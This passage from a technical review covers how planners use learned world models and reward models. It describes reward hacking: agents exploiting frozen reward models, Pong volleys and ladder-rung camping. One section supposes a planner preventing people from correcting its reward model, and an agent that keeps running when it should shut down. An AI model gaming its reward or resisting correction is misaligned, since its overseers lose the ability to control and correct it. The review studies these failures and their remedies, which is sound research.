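They also evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also made large errors about the policies the same agents learned later. These errors limit planning, because a search can't find a better policy unless the model predicts that it is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

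MuZero's policy network guides its search towards promising actions. He et al. removed this guidance by treating all actions alike, and they replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts inside the model, so the search depended on the learned model alone. The search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search with the game's real rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The policy network apparently both saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate.

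The reward stayed the same throughout these tests, so unfamiliar behaviour was enough to cause the failures. A new reward would require unfamiliar behaviour and also make the policy network a poor guide. An outdated policy does more harm here than in TD-MPC, because it influences which branches the search explores, and the experiments suggest engineers can't simply switch it off. As He and colleagues caution, their results don't carry over directly to other agents, especially those with additional training signals.

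An inaccurate model can still be good enough for choosing between plans, because this only requires ranking them correctly. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) examines the use of frozen world models to compare policies, and points out that the ranking of two policies depends on the difference between the model's errors on them. If the warehouse model underestimates progress by 0.2 in every plan, the best plan still comes first. If it never predicts damage, its error is 0 for plan C and +5 for plan B, so both score 0.5 and the planner can't distinguish them. When the reward was $p$ alone, the same model's error was 0 for both plans. A good ranking under the old reward is therefore weak evidence of a good ranking under the new one.

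The more candidate plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to choose one that the world model overrates, because it picks the highest score. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* proposes RAVEL, a method that uses the model's rollouts to decide which policies to compare, but eliminates a policy only when real outcomes justify it. Engineers who swap a reward could likewise rely on real outcomes to rule out policies before trusting the old model.

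### What training on one reward leaves out

MuZero's loss includes values and policies as well as rewards. Havens, Nagarajan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction*, used only rewards. Their encoder, world model and reward network learn together to predict the rewards over the next several steps. They prove that this suffices for planning. If the average squared error over $H$ steps is at most $\varepsilon^2$ for every sequence of actions, the resulting plan earns at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ less than the best possible plan over that horizon. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a horizon of 12 steps, the shortfall is at most about 0.69. The guarantee applies only to the reward that the model learned to predict.

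In their main experiment, Havens and colleagues showed an agent several pendulums but rewarded it for swinging up only one of them, while the others moved at random. They compared their method with a more general one, which learned its latent states by predicting all the pendulums and used a separately trained reward predictor. Both methods learned from 20,000 steps of random movement. The table gives average scores, and scores closer to zero are better.

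| Number of pendulums | Latent states from reward prediction | Latent states from state prediction, separate reward predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −138 | −138 |
| 2 | −164 | −452 |
| 5 | −166 | −858 |
| 15 | −185 | −922 |

With a single pendulum, separate training did no worse than joint training, but with even one irrelevant pendulum added, it did far worse. The size of the latent state probably explains much of this, because Havens and colleagues limited it to three numbers throughout. Three numbers are enough to describe one pendulum, but describing fifteen fully takes 45. The reward-trained model could use all its capacity for the pendulum that affected the reward, whereas the general model had to compress all of them. The experiment doesn't show whether a larger latent state would have closed the gap.

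Havens and colleagues didn't test a new reward. Their method was efficient because it was selective about what it learned, and nothing in its training objective preserved information about the second pendulum. It would therefore have been at a disadvantage if they had switched to a reward that depended on that pendulum.

Vakalis measured this loss of information directly. In her test environment, a program generates images from four slowly changing hidden quantities and adds a distracting pattern that dominates the picture. A world model in the style of DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, learns to reconstruct the images and predict a target that depends on the hidden quantities. Vakalis then freezes the model and fits a linear probe to recover all four quantities from its latent states. She reports $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe recovers. Recovering the quantities directly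 from the images gives an $R^2$ of about 0.85.

The reader achieved an $R^2$ of only 0.10 when the target was a single weighted sum of the four quantities, as in an ordinary reward, and 0.77 when the target consisted of all four. Vakalis then varied the number of independent targets from one to four, and the latent states came to contain as many of the quantities as there were targets. Giving a single target more weight in training didn't add any quantities. The same pattern appeared when the model learned the targets through its value network.

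In the warehouse, a model trained on a reward that includes damage may therefore still not work for a reward that weights damage differently. Suppose training on $p - 5d$ produced the latent state $z = p - 5d$. In a plan D, the robot delivers the parcel but scuffs it slightly, with $p = 1$ and $d = 0.1$. Plans C and D then share the latent state 0.5. If the designers change the reward to $p - 20d$, plan C is still worth 0.5 but plan D is worth −1, and nothing that reads only the latent state can distinguish them. Training the model to predict $p$ and $d$ as two separate targets would avoid this problem. Grimm and colleagues' result on weighted sums leads to the same recommendation.

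Training on a single reward does much less harm when another training signal already captures the relevant quantities. In a control task where every image plainly shows all four quantities, Vakalis found that reconstructing the images was enough to preserve them, whether the model was trained with no reward, one reward or the full set of targets. The agent with one reward earned at least 90% as much as the agent with the full set.

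However, a model trained without rewards can leave things out too. In another of Vakalis's environments, one parameter affects the observations only through a subtle pattern over time. Tracking it would have reduced the model's prediction loss by about 0.3%, and none of the five models that learned only from prediction did so. After Vakalis added the parameter as a training target, one training run recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.78, and another recovered it only when she gave the new target ten times the weight. A warehouse model could likewise miss a hairline crack that hardly changes the camera image, however much the crack matters to the customer. Vakalis describes this last experiment as exploratory, and all her environments are artificial.

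### Rewards that arrive after training

Plan2Explore, an agent by Sekar and colleagues, explores before it has a task, so its world model can't specialise in one reward. They tested it on 20 simulated control tasks, using only camera images as input. In the strictest test, they froze the world model after exploration and trained a reward predictor and policy for each task without any further experience.

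Plan2Explore almost matched the overall performance of Dreamer, an agent of the same design that received the task's rewards throughout its training. It did better than Dreamer on one task, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop. In another test, Plan2Explore explored for only 1,000 episodes and then adapted to each task with 100 to 150 episodes that included rewards. It was then competitive with Dreamer on all the tasks tested.

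Sekar and colleagues also tested how well a world model trained for one task works for others. They trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used its world model for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. The model did about as well on these tasks as one trained on random movements, while Plan2Explore did well on all of them.

This result resembles that of the warehouse model that dropped $d$, but the cause may be different. Dreamer's world model also learned to reconstruct images, so its latent states may well have contained enough about the cheetah's movements to score a backflip. Its narrow experience seems a more likely problem, since an agent that practises running forward seldom flips over. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Each calls for a different remedy, either a training objective that keeps the relevant information or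 data that includes the relevant events, and neither remedy would fix the other problem.

Plan2Explore's rewards came from exact formulas. The reward for running backward, for example, rises in proportion to speed, up to a maximum at 10 metres per second. Nobody has such a formula for damage in a warehouse. ReQueST, introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), instead learns the reward from a user's judgements. It generates hypothetical behaviours chosen to be informative about what the user wants, and fits a reward model to the user's feedback on them. A warehouse manager could judge an imagined collision before the robot had a real one.

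ReQueST needs a world model to generate the examples. According to *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022), which adapted ReQueST for a comparison, the original method learns that model from random sampling in the environment, so rewards play no part in its training. The original tests used handwritten digits, a simple navigation task and a car racing game with image input. The reward models transferred well to new environments and required fewer questions to the user than methods adapted from earlier work. Before the agent was deployed, the procedure also revealed reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the user wants.

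These results are encouraging for separate training, because the reward model learned from imagined behaviour before the agent acted on it. But random movement is a poor way to explore a complicated environment. A robot that moved at random would seldom complete a delivery, so its world model would have little data for simulating one. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* identifies the need for a good world model as the method's main practical limitation. One remedy it suggests is to keep training the generator of examples on data from the agent as it learns. Training would then be joint in its data, though not in its gradients.

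A reward model may also have to score something other than a predicted state. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) describes Diffuser as a planner that generates whole trajectories of states and actions and refines them by gradually removing noise. It doesn't roll out candidate plans through a separate world model. A network that predicts a plan's total reward can guide Diffuser by pushing each intermediate version of the plan towards a higher score.

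But the intermediate versions are still partly noise. Halfway through, the warehouse plan might put the robot inside a shelf at one moment and at the loading dock the next. A reward model trained only on finished plans could give such a plan almost any score and steer it in a useless direction. Designers would have to train the reward model on plans with different amounts of added noise. They could do this after training the generator and without changing it, so the generator could still serve a new reward. However, they couldn't plug in an existing reward model trained only on clean plans.

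### Planning towards a goal image

Many recent systems with reward-free world models score plans by how far their predicted outcomes are from a goal image, instead of using a reward model. Changing the goal requires only another image. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) compares several of these systems on four tasks, including navigating between two rooms and moving a cube with a robot arm. All the world models learned from recorded images and actions without reward labels.

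DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a frozen, pretrained image network extracts, succeeded in 84.8% of attempts on average. LeWorldModel, which trains its encoder and predictor together, reached 85.8%. Gao and Xu's faster version, which predicts the result of a series of actions directly instead of step by step, reached 90.5%. They raised this to 92.0% by penalising plans when two ways of calculating the final state gave different results. None of these systems learned from a task reward, so the figures don't measure how much performance an agent loses by learning a general model.

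A goal image shows one desired outcome. It doesn't show how bad a broken vase is compared with a late parcel, but a reward model could learn this from people's judgements. If no plan reaches the goal exactly, the planner ranks the shortfalls by their distance from the goal in the latent space, and the designers don't directly control that distance.

Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction doesn't settle what this distance will be. Take an encoder $E$ and a predictor $h$ that are exactly right, and any invertible matrix $M$, which stretches or rotates the latent space. Then

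$$E'(s) = M E(s), \qquad h'(z, a) = M \, h(M^{-1} z, a)$$

is another world model that is exactly right. It converts each latent state back to the old coordinates, makes the old prediction and converts the result again. Since $M$ can stretch some directions more than others, two perfect models can disagree about which of two goals is closer.

In the warehouse, suppose the latent state is $(p, d)$ and the goal image shows a clean delivery, which is $(1, 0)$. Plan C ends at $(0.5, 0)$, a squared distance of 0.25 from the goal. Plan D, the delivery with a scuffed parcel, ends at $(1, 0.1)$, a squared distance of 0.01, so the planner chooses it. If another training run produced the latent state $(p, 10d)$, plan D would end at $(1, 1)$, a squared distance of 1, and the planner would choose plan C. Both world models predict equally well. The two plans score the same under the rule $p - 5d$, and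 plan C scores higher under $p - 20d$, but distance scoring can't take either rule into account.

Sommer and Schilling therefore replace the distance with a critic, a network that estimates how many steps remain between a latent state and the goal. They train it on recorded trajectories, using two existing reward-free world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM, which they keep frozen while training the critic. The critic is a value function for reaching a goal, and it still requires a goal image. But the experiment comes close to directly testing whether a new scoring network can be plugged in, because they ran the same planners with the distance and with the critic. The table gives success rates for LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method, the kind of search that PlaNet uses.

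| Task | Latent distance | Learned critic |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, goal 25 steps away | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Two rooms, goal 100 steps away | 13.3% | 73.0% |
| Moving a jointed arm, loose tolerance | 98.7% | 88.0% |
| Moving a jointed arm, tight tolerance | 80.3% | 63.3% |
| Placing a cube, goal 25 steps away | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Placing a cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0% | 77.7% |

The critic helped most in the two-room task, where a wall can separate places that look close together. It did worse than plain distance with the jointed arm, for which distance was already a good guide. The cube success rates are inflated, since a robot that does nothing succeeds 56.0% of the time with the nearer goals and 45.3% with the farther ones. The choice of world model also mattered. With PLDM, the critic made almost no difference on the longer two-room task, where the success rate was 52.0% with distance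 and 49.3% with the critic. A scoring network trained afterwards can work on a frozen world model, but engineers have to check each combination.

Sommer and Schilling also replaced the hand-designed search with RP1, a network they trained to improve plans. RP1 used 9 rollouts per decision instead of 9,000 and raised the success rate on the nearer cube goals to 92.7% with LeWorldModel. However, RP1 is less modular than the search, because engineers have to retrain it for each world model and each planning distance.

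Some of the remaining failures came from the world model. LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even though the gripper had missed it, and better scoring of the predicted states can't correct that error. Sommer and Schilling collected the trained planner's attempts, fine-tuned the world model on them and retrained the planner. Success on the nearer cube goals rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM. Both world models were first trained without a reward or planner, but they gave the best results after fine-tuning on the planner's attempts.

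## What happens when a planner searches against a reward model trained without it?

Even if the world model predicts every outcome correctly, a search over many plans favours those that the reward model overrates. This is called exploiting the reward model, though it requires no intent. Engineers usually test a reward model by its average error over a sample of outcomes, but that average is a poor guide to its error on the one plan the planner picks.

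### Why good average accuracy isn't enough

Suppose every plan is truly worth 0, and the reward model's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are correct on average, but the highest score is about 1.5 among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000, and all of it is error. With PlaNet's 10,000 sequences per decision, the highest score would be about 3.9 if their errors were independent.

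Searching is still worthwhile if the plans differ in true worth. If that worth also follows a standard normal distribution, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has a score of about 4.6 but a true worth of only about 2.3. That is still more than the planner would get by comparing fewer plans.

This depends on the errors being normally distributed. Another reward model might be exactly right about almost every plan but overestimate one in a thousand, at random, by 10. Its mean squared error would be 0.1, against 1 for the model with normal errors, so it would look ten times better in an ordinary test. The table shows the winning plan's average true reward with each model.

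| Plans compared | Normal errors | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

With 1,000 plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overestimated by 10, and the planner then picks such a plan almost regardless of its true value. Comparing more plans now makes the result worse. Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, do the most damage in a search.

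A guarantee for the planner therefore requires a bound on the largest error rather than the average one. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the chosen plan is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best plan, because the model may overestimate the chosen plan by $\varepsilon$ and underestimate the best plan by $\varepsilon$. For the model with rare errors, $\varepsilon$ is 10.

Errors can also be correlated, which sometimes helps, since an error shared by every plan doesn't affect the ranking. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors of any two plans, the best of 1,000 worthless plans scores about 1.0 instead of 3.2. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) relies on this effect when it scores two versions of an agent with the same frozen networks, so that much of the error should cancel in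 the comparison.

Correlated errors do harm when they occur across the steps of a single plan, because they add up instead of partly cancelling. If each of 12 steps has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the total error has a standard deviation of about 3.5. If the same error recurs at every step, the standard deviation of the total is 12. Errors shared by similar plans are also a problem, because PlaNet's whole search can converge on a group of plans with the same overestimate, and the final candidates then agree only because they share an error.

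Reward models also tend to make their largest errors on outcomes unlike their training data. For example, a warehouse reward model may have learned from ordinary deliveries, while the planner's search also considers throwing the parcel. Suppose the planner scores 1,000 worthless plans, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 900 familiar plans and 3 on the 100 unfamiliar ones. The highest score will be about 1.6 among the familiar plans and about 7.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan. Testing the reward model on familiar outcomes would not reveal these larger errors.

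### Experiments with frozen reward models

The closest experiments don't use a planner. In most of them, researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on its scores by trial and error. Like planning, this searches for high scores, though more slowly, and it can find the same errors in the reward model. These early experiments used games and simulated robots. Most of the training labels came from programs that knew the true reward, so human mistakes explain little of what went wrong.

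Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on rewards learned from comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one variant they collected them all at the beginning, using 700 computer-generated labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. They averaged the results over five runs for the robotics tasks and three for the games.

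The variant performed poorly. As the agent learned, it reached situations that the early clips didn't cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. This is strong evidence against training a reward model only on an incompetent agent's behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about a reward model trained separately on broad data.

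Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested reward models with much better data. They first trained agents and reward models together on nine games, using up to 6,800 labels. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, new agents trained against a frozen reward model did much worse than agents trained alongside one. In the runs that Ibarz and colleagues plotted, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed. A finished reward model ought to make a task easier to learn, but the new agents didn't do significantly better in any of the nine games. They found loopholes even though the test was easier than strictly separate training, because the reward models had already learned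 from a successful agent's behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only after the feedback had stopped, because while it continued, labellers could mark down an exploit once it became common.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied when such relearning fails. In HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated robot learns to run, they trained the original agent for between 1 million and 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents on each. Training the original agents for longer improved them but made the new agents worse.

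The likely reason is that a better-trained agent produces mostly good behaviour, so the comparisons contain little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new agent starts out behaving badly, so it gets poor guidance from the reward model. This failure may matter less for a capable planner, which doesn't have to learn the task from the reward model. The effect also didn't appear in a small grid world.

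In another experiment, which is closer to planning, the agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms in a 20-by-20 grid. McKinney and colleagues used the exact rules of the grid to calculate a near-optimal policy for the learned reward, much as a planner with a perfect world model could, instead of training a new agent. The original agents had seldom visited the other room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes gave that room's cells very high scores. With a single reward model, some of the new policies did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

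Later experiments are more encouraging. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a human-written reward function and learn a correction from comparisons. Their training favours lowering scores that are too high over raising others. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were near-optimal in three environments, but performance declined with much longer training in a glucose monitoring task. The repair also depended on comparisons involving behaviour optimised for the flawed reward, so its training data wasn't separate from policy optimisation.

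Opryshko and colleagues used four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, each with a flaw in its reward signal. In one, a robot arm gets a bonus of 50 for staying in a small region for 15 frames, which is unrelated to its task. They trained reward models on data in which no agent had exploited the flaw, then froze them. Agents using the frozen models matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The training data contained ordinary rewards but no examples of the bonus, so the reward model had not learned to reproduce it.

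One exception was Tomato Watering, where the agent can use a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato. The agent exploited the frozen reward model there, probably because the false observations looked like success. These reward models learned from numerical rewards, which contain more information than human comparisons, so the results may not carry over to a reward like damage in the warehouse.

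Fixed data can also be enough when the agent is trained only on fixed data. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes a method that learns a distribution over reward functions from comparisons of recorded behaviour, then trains an agent on recordings. On selected tasks, agents could learn behaviour that the recordings didn't explicitly show. Methods for learning from recordings usually discourage actions missing from the recordings, which also keeps the agent near outcomes that the reward model can evaluate.

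Freezing a reward model therefore doesn't always lead to exploitation. The failures mostly occurred where the new agent went beyond the reward model's data, and a planner that considers thousands of plans per decision has many opportunities to do that.

### How much harm exploitation could do

A planner acts as an adversary to its reward model. The search tends to find plans that the reward model scores too highly, because finding such a plan is often easier than solving the task. On an optimistic view, this also limits the danger. The chosen plans would score highest because of noise in the reward model, so the agent would behave incoherently instead of pursuing a coherent alien goal. Its planning ability would be useful only as far as its reward model was accurate. If the reward model used the same kind of network as the world model, it might also generalise about as well as the world model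 does.

A more pessimistic view assumes that human judgements are perfect but too expensive to collect for every plan, so the planner must use a model of them. When researchers search for the image that a classifier rates as most dog-like, they can get a strange pattern instead of a dog. The outcomes that a reward model rates highest could be just as strange, and most strange states of the world are bad for people. A planner could also find a catastrophic plan in its world model and carry it out before anyone could correct the reward model. The planner might even prevent the correction if the current reward model gave a low score to futures in which people changed the reward model.

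The two views differ partly over whether an agent keeps exploiting the same errors in the reward model. An agent that replans at every step could abandon an exploit halfway if each new state brought different errors. But a frozen reward model always gives the same state the same score. The Pong agents repeated their volleys, and in the three Atari games the predicted reward rose steadily as agents learned the exploits. This consistency counts against the claim that exploitation produces only incoherent behaviour. The behaviour was also narrow, though, and nothing in these experiments resembled the pursuit of a broad goal.

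Harm also depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the world model and the reward model are wrong about the same unfamiliar situations, a plan will often fail to produce the high-scoring outcome it was chosen for. Separate training weakens this protection, because a world model trained on broad experience may be accurate in situations where a reward model trained on a few thousand judgements is wrong. The planner can then successfully carry out a plan whose score was too high.

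Incoherent behaviour isn't necessarily safe either. A warehouse robot that exploits a different error every minute can still knock over shelves. The optimistic view is more convincing about dangers that require a stable aim over many decisions, such as resisting correction. The agents in the experiments could not interfere with their own training, so the results don't settle that part of the disagreement.

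### Means scored as ends

A reward model can mislead a planner even about familiar situations, because of how people judge behaviour. The standard method assumes that a person compares two clips, $A$ and $B$, by the rewards earned within them:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{t \in A} r(s_t) - \sum_{t \in B} r(s_t)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ of the clip. But people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot in a grid that earns a reward only when it reaches a treasure. Two clips that end before the treasure have the same total reward, yet a person will prefer the one in which the robot moves towards it. The method can fit this preference only by assigning a reward for getting closer. It then treats the value of a state, which is the future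 reward the state is likely to lead to, as reward earned in that state.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that a learned reward can equal the value function up to a constant. This happens with unlimited data if people choose between single steps from the same state according to where those steps lead, and the comparisons link all the states. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

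The main example shows that a little confusion can be enough to cause the worst possible behaviour. An agent starts in a resting state with a reward of 0 and has, say, a 1% chance at each step of leaving it for an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There it can wait or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of, say, 100 and returns it to the resting state. Suppose the reward model is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 instead of −1, because something good usually follows.

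| | Moves on to the goal | Waits in the intermediate state |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward per step | 0.97 | −1 |
| Average score per step | 1.03 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the score waits in the intermediate state forever, because that state is easy to stay in and the goal is hard to revisit. A delivery robot could have the same incentive if people gave it credit for standing at the customer's door with the parcel. A planner with a value function would count the expected success twice, once in the rewards along the rollout and again in the final value term.

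Marklund and colleagues find a similar pattern in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must climb a ladder on its way to a key. Agents trained on the learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely because they could keep collecting the predicted reward there, whereas completing the level ended the game. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that an agent meant to shut itself down might keep running if it earned credit for steps towards shutdown. Their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition to be too strict for real environments.

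Crediting behaviour that usually comes before success can also help during training, which makes the problem easy to miss. With 1,400 computer-generated labels, Christiano and colleagues found that simulated robots trained on the learned reward did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave this credit. In some of Ibarz and colleagues' games, human labels made performance worse. The labellers were told to judge only the visible outcome, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in promising directions. This created "reward pits" in which agents repeated fruitless behaviour.

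People's expectations about what follows a clip also depend on the agent they have in mind. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. In separate simulations, it was often suboptimal for labellers to assume a perfect agent. Suppose warehouse staff mark down a fast turn because they expect the robot to lose control afterwards. A stronger planner could make the turn safely, but the reward model would still penalise it. Staff might also reward lifting a heavy parcel because the old robot always put it down carefully. A new planner could then earn that reward without putting the parcel down carefully.

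Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose separating the two parts of a judgement. Their method scores each clip by its bootstrapped return,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

and learns both $r$ and $V$ from people's choices. The value $V$ at the end of the clip represents what people expect to happen next, whether or not they are right. Engineers can then discard $V$ and attach only $r$ to the planner. For example, someone who wrongly believes that the edges of a grid are connected may prefer a robot that moves away from the treasure. The method can attribute this choice to a mistaken expectation instead of a desire to be at the edge.

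Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method recovers a suitable reward function if people's goals can be expressed as a reward and their judgements of clips match a single consistent picture of how events would continue. In their simulations, it recovered the reward even when the simulated person had false beliefs. The method also works if people judge only the visible rewards. But real labellers may imagine different futures for different clips. Marklund and colleagues also warn that perfect separation may be too difficult and that even a small remaining error can be serious.

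### Remedies that leave the reward model fixed

The simplest protection against random errors is to average several reward models. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to about 0.45, so the best of 1,000 worthless plans scores about 1.4 instead of 3.2. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best plan still scores 2.5. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the models share, and models trained on the same examples can easily share mistakes.

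In the two-room grid, McKinney and colleagues found that an ensemble of five reward models eliminated the failures, and every new policy did at least as well as the original agent. The spurious high scores differed between models, so averaging reduced them. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three, but their agents still failed when the reward models were trained only on early behaviour, because none of the three had data about what came later.

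Engineers can also subtract a penalty for disagreement between reward models. Suppose three models score a familiar plan at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an unfamiliar one at 6, 0 and −1. The unfamiliar plan has the higher average, 1.7 against 1.0. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers it to −1.4, while the familiar plan still scores about 0.9. But the search then favors plans that all the models overestimate, which the penalty can't detect. The penalty also makes the planner reject good plans that are new. If the penalty is strong enough, an agent might try to stop the world from changing, since change produces unfamiliar situations.

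Another approach penalises plans that are unlikely under a trusted policy. This keeps the planner near behaviour that people have already judged, but it helps only if the trusted policy is good. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed their repair method for tasks without such a policy. Staying close to old behaviour also limits improvement. In Opryshko and colleagues' robot tasks, policies that stopped learning after initial training did substantially worse than agents trained on the true reward.

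Opryshko and colleagues' own method allows more change. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. The current reward model and value function score both copies, and the agent keeps the experience only if it doesn't lower the score. In all seven tasks, this performed as well as training on the true reward. However, it requires clean data at the start and extra computation for every check. The reward model also keeps learning from accepted experience, so it isn't entirely fixed.

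Quantilisation limits the search. The planner draws plans from a base distribution, such as past deliveries, and chooses at random among those the reward model scores highest, for example the top 10%, instead of always picking the best one. No plan can then be more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one in 10,000 ordinary deliveries wrecks a shelf, at most about one in 1,000 chosen plans will do so, however wrong the reward model is.

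Choosing this way from 1,000 plans gives an average true worth of about 1.7 when the reward model makes rare large errors, compared with 1.4 for the top-scoring plan. With normal errors, it gives only 1.2, compared with 2.3 for the top-scoring plan. The protection also depends on a safe base distribution, which PlaNet's random action sequences don't provide. The risk accumulates over many decisions, and if good plans are extremely rare in the base distribution, a quantilising planner will seldom choose one.

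These remedies do little when a reward model scores a means as if it were an end. The top rung of the ladder is a familiar state, and reward models trained on the same judgements will all give it a high score, so neither averaging their scores nor penalising disagreement would make the agent leave it.

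## What does joint training fix, and what does it cost?

A planner exposes errors in its reward model by exploiting them, but a frozen reward model can't learn from this. The usual remedy is joint training. The term covers three arrangements, and each addresses a different failure.

| What the parts share | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Gradients: reward errors adjust the encoder and the world model | The latent state lacks something the reward depends on |
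| Data: people label the plans that the planner proposes | The reward model overrates plans unlike its training examples |
| Update schedule: the reward model learns whenever the encoder does | The reward model expects an outdated latent format |

Engineers can adopt one part of joint training without the others. Havens and colleagues' pendulum agent shared gradients but not planner data, and Han and colleagues' robot shared data but not gradients.

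### Following a reward error into the encoder

Agents such as TD-MPC train most of their networks on one combined loss. With explicit weights, it looks like this:

$$L = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big[ c_1 \,\| h(z_t, a_t) - \mathrm{sg}(E(s_{t+1})) \|^2 + c_2\, \ell(r(z_t), y_t) + c_3\, \ell(V(z_t), v_t) \Big]$$

The first term, for dynamics, compares the world model's prediction $h(z_t, a_t)$ with the latent state that the encoder $E$ computes from the next observation. The second compares the reward model's score with the recorded reward $y_t$. The third compares the value function with a target $v_t$, computed from a reward and a later value estimate. The function $\ell$ measures the error, for instance as a squared difference, and the weights $c_1$ to $c_3$ set how much each error counts. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means the optimiser treats the target as fixed, so it can't reduce the error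 by changing how the encoder computes the target. *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss of this form, with equal weights, for an agent called BOOM.

The first latent state $z_0$ comes from the encoder, and the world model predicts the later ones. The chain rule therefore carries a reward error at step $t$ back through every prediction to the encoder's weights $\theta_E$:

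$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_E} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r} \cdot \frac{\partial r}{\partial z_t} \cdot \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial z_{t-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_0} \cdot \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial \theta_E}$$

Suppose the warehouse robot's encoder computes $z = p + kd$, where $k$ is a learnable weight, and the reward model outputs $z$. At first $k = 0$, so the latent state does not depend on damage. Plan B, with $p = 0.5$ and $d = 1$, scores 0.5 instead of −4.5, an error of 5. The derivative of the squared error with respect to $k$ is $2 \times 5 \times d = 10$. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update changes $k$ to −1 and reduces the error to 4. Further updates move $k$ towards −5, where the score is correct.

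If the gradient stopped at $z$, $k$ would stay at 0, and no reward model could distinguish plan B from the harmless plan C. Shared gradients fix this, but they turn the latent state into $p - 5d$, and a reward model can't use that to compute a reward that weights damage differently.

### Labelling what the planner proposes

Shared data addresses exploitation. Christiano and colleagues' usual training procedure collects labels while the agent learns, and the same idea gives a loop for planners:

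1. Fit the reward model to an initial set of labelled outcomes.
2. Let the planner search for the plans with the highest scores.
3. Ask people to label those plans, along with some chosen at random.
4. Refit the reward model to all the labels, old and new.
5. Recompute the value function and the policy, then plan again.

Suppose the reward model gives 3 to a plan in which the robot throws the parcel to its destination. The parcel arrives broken, so $p = 1$, $d = 1$ and the true reward is −4. The planner picks this plan, and a supervisor labels it −4. After the reward model is refitted, the planner returns to plan A, which scores 1.

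The loop depends on the refitted model generalising from one broken parcel to other bad throws. If one plan in 1,000 is badly overrated, a search over 10,000 candidates will include about ten such plans. Correcting them one at a time would take about ten labels for a single decision, and the next decision would bring new candidates. Step 3 also includes random plans because labelling only the highest-scoring plans would correct overestimates but leave good plans with low scores unlabelled.

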